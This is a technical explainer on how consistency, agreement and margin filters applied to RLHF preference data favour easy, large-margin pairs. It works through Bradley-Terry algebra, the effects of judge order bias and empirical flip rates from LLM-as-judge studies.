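# How consistency filtering of preference data favours easy, large-margin pairs

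## What consistency filtering of preference data is

Consistency filtering is a data-cleaning step in training AI language models. Developers train these models partly on comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some of these picks change when the order of the responses is swapped or the question is reworded. A consistency filter discards those comparisons and keeps the ones where the pick stays the same. This removes noise but also changes the mix of comparisons the model learns from.

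The comparisons are used in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, the developer collects human comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores.

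### From a label to a loss

Each record in a preference dataset is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. Suppose a ten-year-old asks why the sky is blue. Response A explains that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B gives the same explanation but uses the term "Rayleigh scattering" without explaining it. An annotator picks A, so the dataset records A as "chosen" and B as "rejected". Annotators often also state how strongly they prefer the chosen response, but according to Lambert, developers most commonly keep only the chosen/rejected label.

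A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Say it gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. To check these scores against the label, the developer needs a rule that turns scores into probabilities, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

Here Δ is the margin, the difference in underlying quality or reward between the two responses. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 0.8 gives 69%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. A close pair has a small margin, so verdicts on it are split almost evenly. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability. The reward model estimates the margin for the sky pair as 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so it predicts that 69% of people would pick A.

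The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label, −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected). For the sky pair, the loss is 0.37. It would have been 1.17 if the annotator had picked B. Each training step changes the model slightly to lower the loss, here by pushing the two scores further apart.

Training on a single label keeps widening the gap, because the loss keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows. Contrary labels limit this. If 100 people judged the sky pair and 69 picked A, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of 0.8. When each pair has only one label, the limit has to come from contrary labels on other, similar pairs. A reward model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice, so it predicts 69% where 69% of people agree. A developer who has many labels for the same pair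 can also train on a soft label, which is the share of people who chose each response, here 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B.

Policy optimization is the last of the three steps ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained). The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the quantity to maximize as E[r(x, y)] − β·D(π ‖ π_ref). The first term is the average reward r for a response y to a prompt x. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model π has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The human labels affect this step only through the reward model.

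Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. For the objective just given, a trained model's implicit reward equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels, and the margin can be computed from the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to the responses. DPO uses this margin in the Bradley-Terry loss. With β = 0.1, if training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response A by 2 and lowered that of the rejected response B by 3, the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 62%, and the loss is 0.47.

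The DPO loss depends only on a difference, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes this as a particular danger when the two responses barely differ, and gives it as the reason for using a variant with an extra penalty. Bielik's developers also used a reward model to select pairs whose responses were distinct enough. However, "barely differ" can refer to wording, and two responses with nearly the same words can still differ greatly in quality if one contains a wrong number. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that most DPO methods treat a marginally better response the same as a vastly better one.

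### Framings and the order-swap check

A framing is a feature of how a comparison is presented, such as its wording, that should not affect the verdict. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a language model chose the funnier of two jokes under four versions of the instructions, which differed in how they worded the question and whether they cast the model as a professional comedian. Each pair appeared equally often in both orders, with the jokes labelled by randomly drawn letters. *Joint Consistency* (2026) reports a similar exercise with solutions to competition mathematics problems. One prompt asked the judge for a probability, another paraphrased that request, and a third asked only which solution was better. Both papers varied the framing to balance out or measure its influence, not to select training data.

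Order may also affect people's judgments. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Verdicts of "slightly better" accounted for 3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points of difference. Stronger models may by chance have written more of the second responses, so the figures do not prove that the annotators were biased. The paper also cites earlier estimates of position bias in language-model judges, which range from 25% to 75%.

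The order-swap check is the simplest consistency filter. The judge sees (A, B) and says whether the first or the second response is better. In a fresh query it sees (B, A) and answers again. The developer translates both answers back into responses and compares them:

| Answer to (A, B) | Answer to (B, A) | Winners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | second | A, then A | keep, label A |
| second | first | B, then B | keep, label B |
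| first | first | A, then B | discard |
| second | second | B, then A | discard |

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, formally defines consistency in a way that covers ties. When the two responses swap positions, a verdict for A must become a verdict for B, and vice versa, while a tie must stay a tie. The swap error is the share of comparisons that break this rule. A judge that answers "tie" both times is therefore consistent, but a filter that requires the same response to win twice will still discard the pair.

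Passing the check does not make a verdict correct either. A judge that always prefers the longer response will pass every time.

### Consistency, agreement and margin filters

A consistency filter keeps a pair only if the same judge gives the same verdict when the framing changes. An agreement filter keeps a pair only if several annotators, judges or reward models give the same verdict, and a margin filter keeps it only if its estimated margin is large enough. People tend to confuse the three because all of them discard "unclear" data, but they need different information and can give different results for the same pair. The sky pair might pass an order swap with a steady judge, but split a panel of three people and fall below any reasonable margin threshold.

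*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a consistency filter in detail. The researchers trained a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to judge responses about images, using pairs of responses that no human had labelled. For open-ended tasks such as captions, the model wrote a response and then a worse version with deliberate errors, such as changing a downtown of skyscrapers to a quiet suburb. For questions with short answers, the model answered many times, and the researchers paired the majority answer with a randomly chosen different one. Each pair therefore had a presumed winner before any judging.

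The current judge then assessed each pair in both orders, with written reasoning. Lin and colleagues kept a pair only if the judge picked the presumed winner both times, trained the judge on the surviving reasoning and verdicts, and repeated the cycle. After four rounds, its accuracy on VL-RewardBench had risen from 0.38 to 0.54, though that gain reflects the whole pipeline, not just the order check. The filter is also stricter than a plain order swap, which only requires the same verdict in both orders. Many of the pairs were far apart before filtering because the researchers aimed for substantial differences over minor edits.

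Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used an agreement filter to build *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They asked three to five people to rate each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They kept the three ratings closest to one another, dropped the pair if those spanned more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. Pairs that came out at 0 stayed in the public dataset, but the team did not train reward models on them.

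The 2024 dataset used the same recipe and shows what each rule removes. The spread rule removes pairs on which annotators strongly disagree, which can happen when they value different things. For example, if a pair is rated −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three ratings are −1, 2 and 3, and their spread of four is too wide to keep the pair. This rule removed 10% of the tasks. The zero rule removes close pairs, whose ratings average out near zero, such as −1, −1 and 1. These were 22% of the samples, so the zero rule removed about twice as many as the spread rule.

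Other developers apply the idea more simply. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that checks labels against two reward models.

Margin filters have been used for longer in large-scale training. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators rated the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than the rejected one. Meta kept pairs with the two stronger grades and discarded pairs of similar responses, both for the reward model and for DPO. Annotators also rewrote some of the chosen responses to improve them, and the rewritten version ranked above the original. These rewrites may have restored some of the fine comparisons that the filter removed.

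Elsewhere in the same project, Meta also filtered ordinary training examples in programming, which are single responses and not preference pairs. It first kept only those with a perfect score for correctness and style. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because this rule removed too many of the hard prompts. The team then revised responses to the hardest problems until they passed.

Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a selection step with much the same effect as a margin filter. In the later stage of training, the language model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the most and least preferred to form a DPO pair. The step sets no threshold, but it takes the pair with the widest reward gap for each prompt and leaves the other responses unused.

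*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent, similar filter. It reports on a family of open Japanese models from October 2026, trained with DPO and without reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the team sampled four responses and had another language model score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They kept the pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. For safety prompts, scored from 1 to 5, they required a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. They also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other. About 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger.

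The published recipes for Llama 3, Qwen2 and LLM-jp-4 all select pairs by margin, while the two-order test is used in training a judge. Evidence about one kind of filter applies to another only to the extent that both remove the same pairs.

Consistency filtering and margin filtering do overlap. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases. Agreement was low among the pairs they had first called "slightly better", so the researchers applied a margin filter and tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. Such filtering can also remove close pairs from evaluation, and the test is then unlikely to show how leaving them out of training affected the model. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports experiments on a dataset in which 26% of annotations were ties, and the researchers left ties out of both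 training and testing.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, verdicts on a close pair are nearly random, so they seldom stay the same when the comparison is repeated, while verdicts on an obvious pair nearly always do. Consistency filtering therefore leaves data that over-represent easy comparisons. A reward model trained on these data may be overconfident or wrong when two good responses differ only slightly.

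Some would discard unstable comparisons anyway, arguing that a verdict that flips was never a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lends this some support. It reports 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical response 15 to 90 points apart on different occasions, but the search looked only for gaps of that size, so it doesn't show how common they are. Others would keep the close pairs because they carry fine distinctions that a good model has to learn. A third option is to keep every comparison and record how uncertain it is, through soft labels or models that allow ties. Chen and colleagues favour this approach and call discarding comparisons wasteful.

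## Why the filter favours obvious comparisons

### The chance that a pair survives

Suppose a judge picks response A over response B with probability p, then repeats the comparison without the first verdict affecting the second. Both verdicts name A with probability p × p, and both name B with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). A consistency filter keeps the pair in either case, so the pair survives with probability

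p² + (1 − p)²

When the responses are equally good, p is 0.5 and the filter keeps the pair 50% of the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time. It keeps 52% of pairs at p = 0.6 and 82% at p = 0.9. The filter therefore removes slightly uneven pairs almost as often as even ones.

Requiring more matching verdicts makes the filter much more selective. A pair survives k independent verdicts with probability p^k + (1 − p)^k. With five verdicts, about 6% of pairs survive at p = 0.5, 9% at p = 0.6 and 59% at p = 0.9. A pair with p = 0.9 is then more than nine times as likely to survive as one with p = 0.5, compared with 1.6 times as likely with two verdicts.

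Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of p = 0.6 corresponds to a margin of about 0.4, and p = 0.9 to about 2.2. A pair's chance of passing the filter depends only on the size of its margin, so a pair with a margin of −2.2 passes as often as one with a margin of 2.2, but usually with the opposite label.

### How order bias sharpens the selection

The formula so far assumes that the framing has no effect on the verdict. In an order swap, however, many judges lean towards one position. The usual model adds a constant b to the margin in favour of whichever response comes first. The judge then picks A with probability σ(Δ + b) when A comes first and σ(Δ − b) when B comes first.

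*DIAL* (2026) traces this treatment of order effects to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges and shows why a single order is not enough. If a judge picks A when A comes first, the choice could reflect a preference for A or for the first position. With both orders, the average of the two log-odds gives the margin, and half their difference gives the bias.

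Take b = 2 and an even pair. The judge picks A 88% of the time when A comes first and 12% of the time when A comes second. Both verdicts name A with probability 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10.5%, and the same goes for B. Only 21% of such pairs survive, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. At Δ = 2 the figure is 50%, and at Δ = 4 it is 88%. Multiplying out the probabilities gives a compact formula:

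P(survive) = cosh Δ / (cosh Δ + cosh b)

Here cosh x is (e^x + e^(−x))/2, which is smallest at zero and grows in both directions. Survival therefore rises with the size of the margin, falls with the size of the bias, and is 50% when the two are the same size.

Real judges can have a bias as large as 2. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four open families compare responses in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. The Gemma 2 judge reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs. Independent noise can't explain this, because two noisy verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A judge that ignored content and picked the first response 88% of the time would produce Gemma's reversal rate, and 88% corresponds to b = 2. The same calculation for the Yi 1.5 judge, which reversed on 53.4% of pairs, gives 63%, or a b of about 0.5.

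Developers often run judges on settings that always return the most probable answer. Such a deterministic judge picks A in the first order if Δ + b is positive, and in the second if Δ − b is positive. With b = 2 and Δ = 1.5, these values are 3.5 and −0.5, so the verdict flips. With Δ = 2.5 they are 4.5 and 0.5, so A wins both times. The filter removes every pair with |Δ| below |b| and keeps every pair above it, so it acts as a margin filter whose threshold is set by the judge's order bias rather than by the developers. If the judge has no order bias, the threshold is zero and every pair passes, however close.

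*The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses the same algebra on graded verdicts, which run from +2 (the response in the first slot is much better) to −2 (the response in the second slot is much better). Suppose a judge rates the first slot slightly better in both orders, scoring +1 and +1. The preference between the responses is half the difference between the scores, which is 0, and the bias towards the first slot is half their sum, which is 1. Scores of +2 and −1 would give a preference of 1.5 and a bias of 0.5, and the filter would keep the pair.

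Some real judges are close to the deterministic limit. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models with these settings. Repeating a comparison in the same order changed none of 100 verdicts for any judge, so a filter that only repeated the question would have removed nothing. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts per judge.

A single value of b is still a simplification. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of news articles, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs. When the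 article came last, it picked the first summary both times on 7% of pairs and the second both times on 26%. Moving the article can therefore change which pairs the filter removes.

### From margins before filtering to margins after

Multiplying the number of pairs at each margin by their chance of survival gives the new mix of margins. The table shows this calculation for an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs in which close pairs are more common than obvious ones.

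| Size of margin | Before filtering | Two verdicts, no bias | Two verdicts, b = 2 | Five verdicts, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 150 | 63 | 19 |
| 1 | 300 | 182 | 87 | 63 |
| 2 | 200 | 158 | 100 | 106 |
| 3 | 100 | 91 | 73 | 78 |
| 4 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 91 |

Pairs with a margin of 0 or 1 make up 60% of the original data. Their share falls to 49% after an order swap with an unbiased judge, 37% with the biased judge and 23% after five verdicts. The share of pairs with a margin of 3 or 4 rises from 20% to 28%, 39% and 47% in the same three cases.

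How much filtering shifts the mix of close and clear pairs depends heavily on the judge and the number of framings. A single order swap with an unbiased judge shifts it only moderately toward clear pairs. An order-biased judge or many independent checks can turn a dataset of mostly close pairs into one of mostly clear ones. The labels on the surviving pairs are also more one-sided than the original verdicts, which may affect the probabilities that a reward model learns to predict.

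### Testing the prediction

If this account is right, verdicts should flip more often when two responses are close in quality. The studies below measured flips but did not train models on the filtered data, so they show which pairs an order-swap filter would remove, but not how removing them affects a model.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma et al., 2025) collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judge models on questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, and DevBench, which covers software development. The judges compared each candidate model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, which was an older language model on MT-Bench and a human on DevBench. Each judge assessed every pair in both orders, and position consistency is the share of pairs for which the outcome stayed the same.

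On MT-Bench, consistency ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On DevBench, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.89, excluding one judge that rarely gave a usable answer. Shi and colleagues plotted consistency against each candidate's win rate and found a U-shaped curve, with consistency lowest where the candidate and the baseline won about equally often and higher where either won more often. Every judge showed this shape, although many points lay far from the curve.

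The win-rate calculation produces part of that curve. A pair with inconsistent verdicts counts as half a win for each side, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. A candidate can reach 90% only if at least 80% of its pairs had consistent verdicts, so consistency has to be high at the edges of the plot. The calculation doesn't force consistency to be low in the middle, so the dip there is the real evidence for the prediction. Win rates also describe a model's answers as a group, so a model that wins half its comparisons could be winning and losing each of them by a wide margin.

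Shi and colleagues also checked whether the flips were random. They asked each judge the same question three times with the answers in the same order, using settings that allow variation, and recorded how often the judge gave its most common verdict. Most judges scored above 0.85, and GPT-4 scored 0.97 on both benchmarks. Three tosses of a fair coin would average 0.75 on this measure, so 0.85 is not far above chance. But GPT-4's score is too high for chance alone to explain why 18% of its MT-Bench verdicts changed with the order.

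Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this more directly by controlling how far apart the responses were in quality. They built two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set, and a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the hard set. A separate reward model confirmed that the scores in the hard set were closer together. Thirteen judges then compared every pair of answers in both orders.

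All thirteen judges were less consistent on the hard set. The share of inconsistent pairs rose from 7% to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 14% to 44% for GPT-5-Chat and from 16% to 50% for GPT-4o-mini. To check that the result did not depend on Gemini's writing style, the researchers rebuilt the hard set with answers from a Qwen model. The judge they retested had almost the same inconsistency rate, 38.6% compared with 38.8% on the original hard set.

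At these rates, if a dataset had equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, 63% of the pairs that passed an order-swap filter with GPT-4o-mini as the judge would be easy. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure would be 55%. Both are likely to be underestimates, because Feng and colleagues counted double ties as consistent, whereas such a filter would discard them.

The hard set resembles the data developers produce when they sample several responses from one model and rank them. A filter would do more harm to such data than to comparisons between strong and weak models.

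Evidence about individual pairs is weaker. If small margins cause flips, a judge should flip more often when it only slightly favours one verdict. Shaik and colleagues tested this by using the gap between the judge's internal scores for the two verdicts to predict flips. The prediction ranked a flipping pair above a stable one with probability 0.74 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is chance. For some judges, then, the apparent margin in one order barely helps predict whether the verdict will flip in the other.

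Zarei and colleagues found that the two summaries were almost as similar to each other in stable pairs as in flipped pairs. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and stable pairs 0.868. This is only a weak reason to doubt the account. The summaries were all about the same length and close to paraphrases of one another, so there was little variation to detect, and similar texts can still differ in quality. When the researchers let judges answer "equal", pairs judged equal in both orders were somewhat more similar than pairs given a winner in both orders (0.893 against 0.865).

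Small margins cause some flips, but others seem to happen because the judge uses different criteria from one comparison to the next. Feng and colleagues cut inconsistency by 16% by asking judges to write down their criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair.

### How much data an order swap would remove

The flip rate is the share of pairs that an order-swap filter would discard. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured it in March and April 2026 for 17 judges, including some of the strongest models of the time. The study used MT-Bench and JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct winner. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that judges kept their verdict in 64.8% of comparisons on average, so a filter would remove about 35%.

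| Source | Judges | Comparisons | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 17 small to frontier models | MT-Bench | 4–19%, mean 10% |
| Norman and colleagues | the same 17 | JudgeBench | 2–38%, mean 17% |
| Feng and colleagues | 13 models | answers from six unequal models | 7–28% |
| Feng and colleagues | the same 13 | answers from one model | 25–57% |
| *PRIMEAPE* | average over its judges | multilingual | 35% |
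| Shaik and colleagues | four open models, up to 8 billion parameters | MT-Bench | 17–38% |
| Shaik and colleagues | the same four | JudgeBench | 32–50% |
| Zarei and colleagues | four models, no "equal" option | length-matched summaries | 24–53% |
| Awuni and colleagues | four older open models | open-ended prompts | 42–79%, overall 55% |

The amount of data the filter discards depends heavily on the judge. On JudgeBench, it would discard 38% of the pairs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but only about 2% with Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who uses a strong judge on clear-cut material will lose little data, so the filter can't change the balance of easy and hard pairs very much. The bias towards easy pairs is greatest with small, cheap judges and with closely matched responses.

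Most of the 17 judges flipped more often on JudgeBench, the harder of the two benchmarks, which fits the account. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often there, about 2% of the time compared with just under 4% on MT-Bench. This is likely because a hard pair is not necessarily a close one. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, and both judges picked the correct answer over 95% of the time when they named a winner. A judge that can solve the problem will see a wide gap between the answers. Whether a pair survives the filter depends on the margin the judge perceives, which may not match the true difference in quality.

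A high flip rate does not prove that a dataset is full of close pairs, because order bias can also cause flips. *OSCAR* (2026) gives an example in which a judge's true sensitivity to quality was 1, but the estimate came out at 0.08 when it left out a position effect of 4. The judge could tell good responses from bad ones, but its order bias made it look as if it hardly could.

### Biases that survive every framing

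Swapping the order of two responses exposes a judge's bias towards a position, because that bias favours a different response in each order. The swap does not expose a bias towards a feature of the response. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes both kinds of bias in one Bradley-Terry formula, with one term for position and another for the judge's affinity for the model that wrote each response. Changing the order does not change which model wrote each response, so the affinity affects both judgements in the same way.

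If c is this second bias, measured as a push towards A, the two verdicts name A with probabilities σ(Δ + c + b) and σ(Δ + c − b). Survival depends on the sum Δ + c, so the filter can't separate Δ from c. Suppose again that b = 2, and that c = 4 because A is much longer than B and the judge favours length. If the responses are equally good, the pair survives 88% of the time, exactly as if A were better by 4. If A is slightly worse, with Δ = −1, the pair still survives 73% of the time, nearly always with the wrong label. The bias can also hide a real difference. If A is better by 4 but the judge is biased against its style by the same amount, the two effects cancel and the filter discards the pair 79% of the time.

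Evidence that judges prefer longer responses is mixed. In Zarei and colleagues' first round, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs on which the judge picked a winner, and all four judges favoured longer summaries. After the researchers forced the summaries to similar lengths, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the original advantage may have reflected better summaries, since a longer summary can hold more information. *PRIMEAPE* reports a length effect of 9.1 points on verdicts about overall quality when one response was at least twice as long as the other, and practically none when the lengths were within 25%. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, though they used only one set of instructions.

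Favouritism towards related models is a clearer case. Awuni and colleagues found that judges supported responses from models in their own family 6.7 percentage points more, on average, than other judges did. Among pairs whose verdict survived the order swap, the gap was 21.1 points. Much of the increase arises because the researchers had counted reversed pairs as draws, which add nothing to the gap. Leaving out these draws, which made up 55% of the data, would by itself raise the gap from 6.7 points to about 15. The surviving pairs also came from a different mix of judges, so 21.1 points is not a clean estimate of the bias. Even so, a developer who trains on the surviving pairs would be using labels in which the favouritism is more concentrated.

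Adding framings helps only if they change what biases the judge. Rewording the question five times will not remove a bias towards length or a familiar style. An agreement filter with judges from several model families could expose a bias towards one family, but it would miss a bias that all the judges share.

Shaik and colleagues tested four small judges on JudgeBench and found that consistent labels were often wrong. When swapping the order of the responses left the verdict unchanged, it was correct only 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the judge. When the swap flipped the verdict, the first verdict was correct 47% to 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. For these judges, an order-swap filter would have removed labels that were close to random, but roughly a third of the labels it kept would have been wrong.

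## The case for discarding unstable comparisons

JudgeBench can show that flipped verdicts are close to guesses only because its pairs have correct answers. Most preference data have none. Nobody can look up which of two poems is better, for example. Supporters of filtering therefore give other reasons for dropping a flipped verdict: it may not express a preference at all, it adds noise to training, and its label is more likely to differ from what a careful person would choose.

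### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that survey respondents often gave seemingly random answers when they met the same policy question again months later. Many of them appeared to have no opinion and to have answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people who rate AI responses sometimes do the same. They divide ratings into four types:

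| Type | What the annotator does | Information about values | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | answers without having a view, because the task requires an answer | none | exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | weak | improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | misunderstands the task or does not read carefully | none | fix the task or screen annotators |
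| Genuine preference | expresses a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | strong | use for training |

The researchers examined how often each type occurs in PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to language models and score the replies. They classified the 44 cases mentioned earlier, in which one person gave the same reply scores at least 15 points apart, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

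These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude when they could not imagine a reasonable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk ended up in that group. PRISM also records scores rather than comparisons, so someone who scores everything more harshly in the evening will look inconsistent in this analysis but may still rank any two replies the same way.

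Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they thought asked for the same thing in different words. In 17% of 281 cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

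Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app had almost the same average rating, 48 and 49, even though 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Individual differences in opposite directions cancelled out, so a developer could have dealt with them by collecting more ratings. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, and more ratings would not have closed that gap. The reactor gap is better evidence that wording can distort a whole dataset, but it depends on one researcher's decision that the two prompts were equivalent. One of them asked for a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms, which a careful reader could consider worse.

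The paper also gives a higher figure for PluriHarms, where 36% of rating pairs were at least 15 points apart. More than half of those pairs came from prompts the researchers expected people to rate differently, such as a mild and a graphic description of cruelty to a cat. The 17% figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences in many comparisons with a clear difference in quality. Their argument applies mainly to ambiguous or value-laden questions, so it supports dropping many of the close pairs that a consistency filter removes. They also point out that a developer can check for unstable preferences cheaply, since showing annotators 5% of their items a second time would add about $250 to a $5,000 project.

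### Counting only choices that do not conflict

Economists face a similar problem when they try to infer what is good for people from their choices. An employee may stay in a pension plan if enrolled by default, but not sign up if joining requires a form. Economists can't tell from her choices alone whether she wants the plan.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the framing. Under their rule, economists should respect unambiguous choices and leave x and y unranked when the choices conflict. A consistency filter applies much the same rule to training data.

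The rule is attractive mainly because it never overrules a choice and needs no theory of what people really want. Bernheim and Rangel illustrate this with someone who chooses y over x a day ahead, but x over y on the day itself. One observer may trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, while another may trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. The choices alone don't show which observer is right, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. Similarly, a developer whose judge prefers whichever response comes first has no obvious reason to trust one order over the other.

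The rule also excludes circular rankings. Suppose someone unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Faced with all three, they could not pick any of them, because a preferred option would always be available. Since they must pick something, the circle is impossible. But this proof needs a choice among all three options, and most preference datasets contain only pairs. A judge could therefore choose consistently when the order of each pair is swapped and still have a circular ranking.

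Bernheim and Rangel are willing to leave two options unranked, but a reward model gives every response a score. If a filter deletes a pair, the model will still rank the two responses, using what it learned from other pairs. Deleting the pair removes a doubtful label, but also the evidence that the two responses were hard to tell apart.

### Less noise in the training loss

According to the estimation argument, labels on close pairs are too noisy to learn from efficiently, even if every label, stable or not, reflects a real preference with some randomness.

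Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, make this argument for a margin filter. By "consistent" they mean that the preference differences in the dataset are similar in size, not that verdicts survive a change of framing. They start from the loss that a reward model would have if many people judged each pair. Let p be the share who prefer the recorded winner, and q the probability that the reward model gives it. The ideal loss is then −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), while the loss from a single label is −log q. The two differ by (1 − p) times the reward model's estimated margin. Squaring this gap and averaging over the dataset, the paper arrives at

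mean squared error = [Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E[(estimated margin)²]

where E is the average over pairs and Var the variance. The first factor is 0.16 if p is 0.6 for every pair, and 0.01 if p is 0.9 for every pair. An equal mix of the two gives 0.085. By this measure, data with large and uniform preference differences should bring the single-label loss closer to the ideal one.

The formula splits the error into two factors, which treats p and the estimated margin as unrelated, although under the Bradley-Terry model each determines the other. If the reward model's margins are correct, the squared error for a single pair is (1 − p)²Δ². This is zero for an even pair, because the reward model gives both responses 50% and the loss is 0.69 whichever label the annotator chose. The error peaks at about 0.08 near a margin of 1.3 and falls to 0.02 at a margin of 3. The derivation therefore doesn't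 establish that the closest pairs distort the loss most.

A better version of the argument is that labels on close pairs give the reward model its noisiest updates. The change a label makes to the two scores has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the label favours a given response. This variance is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 at p = 0.9. But the noise averages out over many pairs, so a developer could also reduce it by collecting more data.

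Lin and colleagues also tested whether their filter picks out pairs with clear preferences. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, and used its scores to estimate each pair's margin. They asked GPT-4 to judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half, and it agreed with the original label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest margins, it gave the same verdict all 12 times on under 40%, and it agreed with the original label less than half the time. A margin filter and a repetition test would therefore remove overlapping but clearly different sets of pairs.

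In the training experiments, a Llama 2 model reached a win rate of 90% when its reward model was trained on the 60% of pairs with the largest margins, compared with 80% for the full dataset. These are the best results from several filter settings, and performance fell when the filter removed much more than half the data. The filtered reward models also gave the preferred responses higher probabilities on average, but did not rank them first noticeably more often. Lin and colleagues count the higher probabilities as an improvement, but they could also be a sign of overconfidence.

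### When small errors rarely matter

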